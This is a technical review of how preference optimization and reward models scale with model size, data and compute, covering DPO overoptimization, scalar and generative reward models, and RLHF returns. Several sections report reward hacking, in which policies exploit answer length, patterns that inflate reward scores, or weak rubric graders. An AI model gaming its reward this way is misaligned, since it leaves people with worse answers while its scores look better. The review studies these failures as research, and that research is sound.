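The 1-billion-parameter model had low win rates and began to overoptimize almost immediately. At the same β, it reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger models. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

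Gao's team found that a larger reward model helped and that policy size hardly mattered. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so an experiment cannot enlarge one without the other. The benefit of size is expected from the earlier reward-model results, but three sizes are too few to establish a formula. A developer who tuned β on the smallest model would probably choose a more cautious value than the largest model needs.

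Small models also relied more on answer length. For each model and checkpoint, Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in implicit reward a linear fit on length explained. Length explained much more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget learns the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad, which in human preference data is often length.

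Adding a length penalty to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the hump. The model still overoptimized, possibly more than before. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* describes this penalty as equivalent to reweighting the starting policy by answer length. The penalty leaves the rest of the objective unchanged, so the policy can still exploit other features.

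### Overoptimization without a reward model

In RLHF, the policy generates new answers during training, and the reward model misjudges some of them. DPO doesn't generate new answers, so it is less obvious how the policy can go wrong.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to answers that are missing from the data. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, all equally likely at the start. If the data compare the first two answers twice and each wins once, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability. A policy that gives each of the three answers a third meets this condition, but so does one that gives the first two 1% each and the third 98%, even though the data contain no comparison involving the third answer.

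RLHF's objective would distinguish these policies because its KL penalty covers every answer the policy gives. The first policy has a KL divergence of zero, and the second has one of about one nat. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, but DPO is guaranteed to reach the same policy as RLHF only if the data cover all the answers the starting policy might produce, and no real dataset comes close to that. IPO has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that it fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities but leaves the third free.

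*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that, with a real language model, the chosen and rejected answers can both lose probability while the ratio of chosen to rejected rises. That probability must go to other answers. To see where, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. All three losses shifted substantial probability onto paths outside the preference data at each of the three values of β tested. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as expected if many policies achieve the same loss.

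Whether the probability goes to good or bad answers depends on how the network generalizes. That could be why larger models degrade less, though the experiments don't test this.

### Do the remedies change the curve?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak for this setting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was before training. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π₀) in DPO's loss with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀), which limits the increase to a factor of about 11. They prove that with enough data, χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. The proof assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy and that implicit rewards stay within bounds.

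The comparison with DPO used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries. The figures are win rates at the end of training, judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

χPO clearly makes a bad setting less harmful. At the standard setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the margin of error, and χPO also declined by the fourth pass. Its policies stayed much closer to the starting policy at the same β. These win rates therefore don't show whether χPO gives a better result at a given KL divergence or mostly keeps the policy from travelling so far along the same curve. The second would still be useful to a developer who can't afford to search for the right β.

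*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the more direct comparison, plotting performance against KL divergence for several methods. Its method, ε-DPO, reached a higher best score than DPO and a better trade-off between performance and KL divergence than TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead weights the loss by a probability ratio to account for the distribution of the starting policy's answers.

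Remedies that depend on the starting policy have a practical weakness because developers often use preference data generated by other models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a method called PEPO for this case. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped significantly, while PEPO's, with suitable settings, rose and levelled off. PEPO also beat χPO, but by less when the starting policy had generated the answers, which is the case χPO's guarantee covers.

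The online variants of DPO deal with the missing answers more directly. The policy generates new answers during training, and people or a judge model compare them, so answers that have become more probable are likely to appear in the data. Zhao and colleagues saw the benefit early. When they trained SLiC on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer. Training converged reliably when they instead used the starting model's own samples, ranked by a separate model.

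But new labels from people are expensive, and labels from a fixed judge bring back the problem of an imperfect proxy, as happened with the story-writing policies of Raychev's team.

### More data and larger models

Adding preference data does not reliably improve the result, because it also matters which answers are compared and how often. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an artificial example with three answers and a policy too simple to represent their true rewards. Training with DPO on 30 comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs, gave a policy with an average reward of 1.17. Training on 60 comparisons, 50 of them on one pair, gave a policy that favoured a different answer and had an average reward of 0.895.

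Taking more samples per prompt can also make performance worse. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, had a policy write many answers to each prompt and followed the usual rule of pairing the highest-reward answer with the lowest. DPO's performance declined as the number of samples grew, but it improved consistently when they instead rejected an answer whose reward was about two standard deviations below the average. Perhaps the worst answer in a very large sample is so bad that the policy learns little from avoiding it. A small experiment with the usual rule would have given the wrong forecast for a large one.

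The largest models in recent studies that vary size or data have tens of billions of parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies DPO to models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, using 150,000 to 260,000 pairs in the final runs. The developers varied the learning rate and the number of pairs, and found that performance rose to a peak that depended on the task, then fell with further tuning. This extends the qualitative pattern to a model almost five times as large as the biggest Pythia, but the developers didn't fit a formula to it. *TUR-DPO* (2026) uses 614,000 pairs, but only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and leaves sizes from 13 billion to more than 70 billion for later work.

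Aouad and colleagues have a law that combines the number of comparisons with the KL budget, but it applies to policies optimized against an explicit reward model. For direct methods, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews how alignment problems change with scale, still relies on the 2024 comparison of Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. There seems to be no published curve for direct methods on the trillion-parameter models that developers now post-train.

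## How do scalar reward models improve with size and preference data?

Scalar reward models, the standard kind that gives each answer one score, usually predict people's choices better when they are larger and trained on more comparisons. But the gains are slow and depend heavily on the source of the comparisons and on the test. Developers can measure how well a model predicts choices on held-out pairs before they optimize any policy. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, and guessing gives 50%. The Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs also accounts for the model's confidence.

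### An early formula for accuracy

Bai and colleagues trained seven reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Every model saw each comparison only once, so its accuracy during training also showed the effect of adding data. For comparisons about helpfulness, they fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10^4))

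where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They don't state the base of the logarithm, but it is probably natural, because elsewhere in the paper they give log(64) as about 4.2. Doubling the data then adds 0.015 × 0.69, or about 1.0 percentage point, and multiplying the parameters by ten adds 0.007 × 2.3, or about 1.6 points. If the base were 10, the gains would be only 0.5 and 0.7 points.

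Bai and colleagues wanted to know whether to collect more data or train larger models. By their formula, doubling the data raises accuracy as much as multiplying the parameters by 2^(15/7), or about 4.4, whatever the base of the logarithms. With 80,000 comparisons and natural logarithms, the formula predicts 65.7% accuracy for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest, so 4,000 times as many parameters add only about six points.

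The formula must fail eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and disagreement among people probably keeps the maximum below that. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. A reward model can predict crowdworkers better than that because it learns their habits, but it can't predict choices that they make inconsistently. Bai and colleagues offer the formula as a rough fit and don't report testing whether it extrapolates. The 72% in the formula already applies to a model of 100 billion parameters, about twice the size of their largest.

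It also covers only one kind of data. When they trained on published comparisons of summaries instead, the learning curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted the larger ones poorly. They concluded that a simple formula would be hard to find, and suggested that the jump might be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries.

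Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons also made the trends less regular. Larger models were less sensitive to the balance between the two, a benefit of size that the formula doesn't include. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight in training, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model.

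### Pretraining on forum votes

Human comparisons are expensive, while public forums contain millions of votes on competing answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed training reward models on forum comparisons first, then fine-tuning them on human comparisons. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, this helped the models learn more from small sets of human comparisons, and the benefit carried over to different fine-tuning datasets. But the experiments used only about 5,000 human comparisons and tested the models on data similar to their training data.

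Before training on human comparisons, all the reward models used to fit Bai's formula were trained on preference pairs from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. D counts only the human comparisons, so a reward model without the earlier training would probably follow a different curve.

Wang's team studied how the forum stage scales. They built about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, each made of two answers to the same question with different net votes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs for a single pass. The choice of forum mattered. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each source, a 7-billion-parameter model was tested on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and scored 84.4% after training on StackExchange, 77.0% on Reddit and 69.0% on Quora. Pairs from the mathematics site alone gave 83.3%,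 even though RewardBench also covers chat and safety. The size of the vote gap between the two answers made little difference.

The effect of more data depended on the type of test:

| Type of test | Better answer | Test loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | The one without a planted flaw | Fell as a power law at all three sizes |
| Objective | The correct one | 1.5B: no improvement on any of six tests; 7B: weak improvement on two, worse on some harder ones; 72B: fell on all six |
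| Subjective | The one that people or GPT-4 preferred | Soon levelled off or rose at all three sizes |

The objective tests give the clearest evidence that small experiments can mislead. Training only the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have suggested that a reward model can't learn anything about correctness from forum votes. The study tested only three sizes, so it can't show whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also give no exponents for their power laws, so a developer can't use the laws to calculate a forecast.

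In the 72-billion-parameter run, the training loss fell steadily with the logarithm of the data until about 12.6 million pairs. It then dropped suddenly, while the gradient, which determines the size and direction of each update, briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. That may be right, but they report only one such drop, in one run, and an accident of the optimization could look similar. In either case, a curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs, four fifths of the data, would not have predicted the drop.

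### Why did the subjective tests stay flat?

Wang's team suspected that the raters in these tests rewarded style, especially length, while the reward models were learning to rely on it less. Early in training, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed roughly constant when the preferred answer was longer, and rose with the logarithm of the data when it was shorter. If the people who label a test like long answers, a reward model that has stopped overvaluing length can score lower on it.

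To check this, the researchers predicted each preference from the gap in reward and differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. Allowing for style considerably changed the results for GPT-4's judgements and for votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. The correction grew with model size and training. It also revealed a benefit from size, as the 72-billion-parameter model now did better than the 7-billion one except on GPT-4's judgements.

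But even after the correction for style, more data brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open. The third subjective test, which used ratings from trained annotators, is especially hard to explain by style, because its curve was flat and the correction hardly changed it. Style therefore seems to have hidden a benefit from model size, but it doesn't explain why 15 million pairs were no better than a few million.

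Forum pretraining still helped the model predict taste after the researchers added human comparisons. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 of them, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted Chatbot Arena votes 66.7% of the time, against 64.8% without forum pretraining. With a different set of 800,000 comparisons, it scored 68.9% with forum pretraining and 68.1% without. Pretraining thus helped more when human data were scarce, as Askell's team had found.

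### Pretraining without preferences

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, removed preferences from the pretraining stage altogether. In their method, POLAR, one language model writes two answers to a prompt, A1 and A2, and a different language model writes a third, B. The reward model sees A1 as a reference and learns to score A2 above B by minimising

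−log σ( r(A1, A2) − r(A1, B) )

The reward model first learns to recognise answers that come from the same policy, whether or not they are good. This training needs no human labels, so computing power is the main limit on the amount of data. The researchers used 184 models and checkpoints to generate 3.6 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned the reward model on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people had ranked. The best answer served as the reference, and the reward model had to score the second-best above the worst.

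In one example, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a correct one-sentence answer. A reworded correct answer scores −1.3, a correct answer that first spells out the word scores −6.5, and a wrong answer in the reference's wording scores −9.5. Correctness affects the score most here, but departing from the reference also lowers it.

Dou and colleagues fitted two power laws to the pretraining loss of five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters:

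L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425), with R² = 0.9886

L = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342), with R² = 0.9912

N is the number of parameters, C is the training compute, and R² is the share of the variation in loss that the fit accounts for. Increasing the parameters tenfold reduces the loss by about 9%, and increasing the compute tenfold reduces it by about 8%.

The R² of 0.99 is weak evidence for a power law. Under the first formula, loss falls by only 12% from the smallest model to the largest. Over such a short range, a straight line in log N would differ from the power law by at most about 0.2%, so five points can hardly show which is right. The scaling analysis also stops at 1 billion parameters, although the team trained models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters that could have tested the extrapolation.

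The formula predicts a pretraining loss about 6% lower for the larger of those two models, which has 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the two predicted human preferences about equally well, with 81.0% for the larger model and 79.8% for the smaller on science and technology questions. The larger model's advantage appeared only in policy training, where all four policies had average scores 0.6 to 3.6 points higher with it as the reward model. It had also seen almost four times as much pretraining data, so its size may not explain all of the improvement.

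A lower pretraining loss may therefore barely change preference accuracy, and accuracy may not reflect differences that affect a policy. The 2026 scaling studies by Aouad and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues measure the end result instead.

POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model also beat a fine-tuned version of Wang's 72-billion-parameter model by 5.8 points on preference tests. The comparison was not quite like for like, because POLAR was trained to use a reference answer and the other models were not. Dou's team tested the other models with and without a reference in the prompt and reported the better result. POLAR needs far fewer human labels than the other models, but pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model took 912 Nvidia H800 chips for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours.

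### Can better labels replace more of them?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that more preference data isn't enough on its own, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after curation. In a test on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than the starting one. With curated pairs, performance kept improving as the data grew. After training on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

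To curate the data, people checked a relatively small number of labels, and language models used these as examples when labelling similar pairs. The process repeatedly searched for pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. In the first round, human curation raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models without human guidance.

The annotators' labels were also more useful when they had more information and better tools. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the starting model by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the task and the qualities to look for raised the gain to 1.1 points, and access to search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, and the researchers had checked that the sets of pairs were similar in quality.

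Liu and colleagues trained seven models of different sizes on the same 26 million pairs, but did not fit a scaling law. The last column shows the gain per doubling in size from the row above.

| Starting model | Average on seven benchmarks | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | – |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | – |
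| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 6.1 |

As models grow, the gains from added size shrink steadily in the Qwen family but double in the Llama family, where the largest model comes from a different release. At 8 billion parameters, the choice of starting model changes the score by 6.5 points, more than the 4.1 points Qwen gains between 1.7 and 8 billion. A formula with only parameters and data would miss this difference, and a curve fitted to one family would mislead a developer using the other.

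These results seem to conflict with Wang's, in which adding more raw forum votes kept improving performance on adversarial tests. The source of the data probably explains much of the difference. When Wang's team discarded pairs whose labels disagreed with an existing reward model, the RewardBench score of a model trained on Quora rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, but the score of one trained on StackExchange rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%. StackExchange moderates its content fairly strictly, so a filter has less to remove. Liu's uncurated pool came from more than 40 sources of uneven quality. A curve relating performance to the number of comparisons therefore holds only for comparisons of roughly the same quality, and developers often run out of the best ones first.

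The two teams disagree about whether the discarded pairs are mislabelled. Liu's team thinks many of them are. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs from the discarded pool and added them to the training data, the average score of their best 8-billion-parameter model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on discarded StackExchange pairs scored only about 20% on RewardBench, so reversing its choices would give about 80%. But they argue that these pairs record real preferences, and that filtering mainly trains the new model to copy the old one's judgements. Benchmark scores can't settle this, because if the benchmarks favour the same kinds of answers as the filter, swapping the labels would raise scores under either explanation.

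## What do more comparisons, prompts and compute buy in RLHF?

A reward model's usefulness depends on how good a policy it helps to train. As developers add comparisons, prompts or compute, that policy usually improves quickly at first and then very little.

For comparisons, there is now a formula. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

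Here M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence the developer allows from the starting policy. Gao's team varied the amount of data in 2022 but found no clean formula for its effect.

### Where the logarithm comes from

The formula comes from a simple model of selection. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each answer's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any one prompt makes a fraction p of the pool relevant. The policy uses the M comparisons to pick a relevant answer, and its average gain over picking without regard to reward has two upper limits:

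from the KL budget: gain ≤ σ√(2K)

from the data: gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The KL limit is the bound behind the square-root curves of earlier experiments. The data limit comes from counting the answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other answers, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than find the best of about 2pM answers. The rest of the proof has the same form as the one for the KL limit, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

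More comparisons help only by revealing a new best answer, and the current best gets harder to beat as the search goes on.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a favourable case to show how closely a policy can approach the upper limit. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which ranks them completely. Picking the best relevant answer gains about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) if the KL budget is large enough. Since log √M is half of log M, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when M is large. Noisy labels don't change the growth rate, though that rate may take more comparisons to appear.

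In practice, the KL budget K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget gives up some of the possible gain, and a larger one lets the policy move further than the data can support. If p stays the same, a hundred times as many comparisons justify only 4.6 more nats of KL divergence.

However, the selection model predicts a plateau beyond that point rather than a fall. Its ideal reward model scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing harder against these scores does not lower the gold reward on average. Real reward models have systematic errors as well as gaps in their data, so the rule probably allows too much optimization for some of them.

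### How well does the formula fit?

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 1,000 prompts and 300 comparisons per prompt, labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained ten reward models in each setting, with M from 600 to 300,000. On 128 new prompts they applied best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also tried exponential tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 sampled answers a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. This approximates the policy that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce.

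Increasing the number of comparisons M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, or by about 40%. A further hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would raise it by only 17%. The gold reward need not rise by the same percentages, because the fitted curves have the form a + b√log M. The percentages also depend on p, the fraction of comparisons relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, √log(pM) more than doubles over the first increase and rises by about a quarter over the second.

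The results rule out growth as fast as √M or M but barely distinguish √log M from log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, R² was 0.992 for √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951. The advantage of √log M was statistically significant only for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies with noiseless labels.

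This uncertainty has a limited effect on forecasts. Suppose both curves agree on the gain from increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. A further hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would then add 59% of that gain under √log M and 74% under log M, so the developer should expect a smaller gain from the second increase under either curve.

The design leaves larger uncertainties. The researchers increased M only by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. More comparisons on the same prompts might help less. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions and found that, for the same amount of data, adding questions improved best-of-n results more than adding solutions to each question.

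The fits also describe the peak's height, not the KL divergence where it occurs, so they don't test the rule for choosing K. With 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6 nats, but with 8,192 answers, best-of-n and tilting can't exceed about 9. The tests didn't use trained policies or human labels. However, the gold scores were visibly skewed on all four prompts the researchers examined, so the formula doesn't seem to need exactly normal rewards.

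### What happens when developers train the policy

Hou and colleagues have some of the broadest evidence on policies trained by reinforcement learning. They trained more than 20 models on chat, mathematics and code, with policies and reward models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. They used the algorithms PPO, which trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

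Sampling more answers to each training prompt is one way to use more compute. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks for a 9-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO. The policy scored 50.7 before RLHF.

| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Sampling four times as many answers added 0.7 points with the small reward model and 0.1 with the large one, which is too little to distinguish from noise. Going from one answer to four gave most of the benefit. The larger reward model helped on mathematics, science and code, but the smaller one did better on a test of general chat. Scores on that test also fell with 16 answers per prompt.

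More prompts helped even less. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and tracked benchmark scores during training. Scores in mathematics and code improved rapidly and then flattened, even though the reward kept rising steadily.

Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion one. The gain also shrank with policy size under a 200-billion reward model, so having a reward model smaller than the policy can't fully explain the drop. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling, but a larger policy starts with higher scores and has less room to improve.

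A larger policy can still reach a higher final score. When Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge that gave its verdict without reasoning, larger policies reached higher ratings. This is compatible with Hou's result, because Raychev's team compared final quality and Hou's compared improvement. As the policy grows, final quality can rise while improvement shrinks, so a forecaster needs to decide which to predict.

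### Why six million prompts were no better than one million

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test at ByteDance in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added 5 million new prompts to an original 1 million and trained a model with about 25 billion parameters. Its overall score was 37.7, the same as with the original prompts alone. The score peaked at around step 3,500 and then gradually declined.

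The explanation was how the reward model scored answers to the new prompts. It compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

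Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. These prompts were harder to learn from and harder to exploit. The researchers also trained on code and mathematics first, where checking against tests or known answers makes the reward more reliable. The two changes together raised the overall score to 38.8. On a harder test, a 150-billion-parameter model improved from 34.0 to 35.4, and prompt selection alone accounted for 1.1 of the 1.4 points. Human evaluators preferred the new recipe, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4.

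When the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts, performance dropped. Whether performance rose or fell with the number of prompts would therefore have depended on how they chose the prompts. The prompts they chose with the 25-billion-parameter model also helped the 150-billion-parameter one.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, describes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its reward model could not reliably score answers to a more varied set of prompts. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, and the final recipe used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data instead. Variety helped Hou's team train a reward model, but it may hurt a policy if the reward model cannot reliably score answers to the prompts.

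### Is the method or the reward model responsible?

Returns could diminish because reinforcement learning makes poor use of a good reward, or because the reward model is fixed and imperfect and eventually stops providing a useful signal. A developer would try a better algorithm in the first case and better scoring in the second.

Some evidence does suggest that the training method limits the gains. In Hou's experiments, best-of-n with the same reward model improved much more with extra samples than PPO did, so the reward model could evidently identify better answers than the trained policy gave. PPO and GRPO also ended with similar scores, so the shortfall wasn't specific to one algorithm. Shen's team found that their RLHF policy only matched the best of five samples from the starting model, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.8 nats. The policy's answers became less varied throughout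 training, which left it with fewer alternatives to learn from.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because best-of-n generates n answers to every test question while a trained policy generates one. Even so, a better reward model would probably not remove the plateau entirely, because the curves Khatri and colleagues fitted level off even with verifiable rewards.

Shen's runs also contain evidence that the reward model limits improvement. Performance on tasks with automatic checks, such as running code, improved throughout training. On tasks where the reward model compared answers with a known correct one, performance improved until about step 2,800. On tasks where it compared them with the starting model's best sample, performance stopped improving at about step 2,100 and then declined. The policy and the algorithm were the same in all three cases, but the tasks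 differed, and creative writing may be harder to improve than code.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues avoided this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by changing only the grader. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical questions, rewarding it according to a checklist for each question. In one run GPT-4o-mini decided which items an answer satisfied, and in another the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of items, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

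With the weaker grader, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger grader, the score improved until the end of training and reached 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the share of newly credited items rejected by the whole panel rose from 39% to 65% under the weaker grader but stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger one. The same method kept improving the policy for longer when the scoring was better, which is strong evidence that an imperfect reward caused the early peak.

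But better grading didn't fix the problems with the checklists. Judges who scored answers without a checklist still preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger grader. The trained model covered more of the required points, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These graders were general language models applying written criteria, so the size of the effect may differ for reward models trained on preferences. In the iterated experiments of Wolf and colleagues, retraining ordinary reward models on new comparisons helped, which supports the same explanation for those models.

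### Which improvements to the reward model matter?

A reward model's accuracy on the best answers may matter more than its average accuracy. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that under a KL penalty, the damage comes mainly from errors among the best answers. On a quality scale u from 0 to 1, the effect of an error grows as e^(u/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.2, an error at the top of the scale has about 150 times the effect of one at the bottom. In the paper's calculations, a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly brings the policy close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence.

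Most comparisons between ordinary samples don't involve excellent answers, which may help explain why adding more comparisons does so little. Zhang and colleagues had a language model refine its grading checklists by looking for differences between pairs of excellent answers. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the initial checklists to 34.4% with the most refined ones. The refined checklists also reduced overoptimization in longer runs.

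A reward model can also be accurate and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for reward models that give nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write. The minimum training time for a given gain scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance at least doubles that minimum. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave very similar scores raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models with more widely spread scores.

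Razin and colleagues also trained the policy directly on the true reward. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the proxies worked better than the true reward, but over longer training the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. Anyone choosing between them after a short pilot run would therefore have picked the wrong reward. The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for a small policy may not be the best for a large one. This might partly explain why Hou's larger policies gained less, but neither team tested it.

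Some of the limit may come from comparisons themselves. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using only comparisons can always select the model people would most prefer. Suppose one policy gives a much better answer to a medical question and another gives a slightly better answer to a cooking question. Each wins one comparison, and the data don't show that the medical answer matters more. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) studies this problem assuming unlimited, error-free comparisons collected on demand, so a shortage of data can't be the cause. The problem doesn't arise in Aouad's selection model, which gives every answer's reward the same distribution, so a ranking is enough to find the best answer.

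## Do judges that reason before scoring improve with size and inference compute?

Judges that reason before scoring improve with both size and inference compute (the computing power a judge uses each time it grades), but size has given larger gains. When a judge grades the same answers repeatedly and takes a vote, most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so votes. Several studies plot these trends, but none seems to have fitted a curve to results from small judges and then tested it on a larger one.

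### From a written judgement to a score

A scalar reward model gives an answer the same score every time it runs, so using more compute at grading time doesn't improve the score. A generative reward model writes text, so the developer needs a rule for turning that text into a score.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, use the probability of a single word. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is

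r = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

In the reasoning version, the model first writes out a check of the solution and then answers the question. Each sampled check can lead to a different probability, so the developer can sample K of them and take the average:

r = (1/K) × Σ P("Yes" | problem, solution, check i, question)

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, but because it averages probabilities, a hesitant "yes" counts for less than a confident one.

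In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution treats $10 as the combined price and gets $8 instead of $16. A scalar verifier gives this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier calculates the correct price and gives the solution an average score of 0.0015 over 32 checks.

Other judges write the score as a number. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM to list criteria suited to the question, criticise each answer and score it with a whole number from 1 to 10. They add up each answer's scores from several judgements. Two answers can easily tie on a single judgement, but ties are less likely with 32 judgements because the totals can range from 32 to 320.

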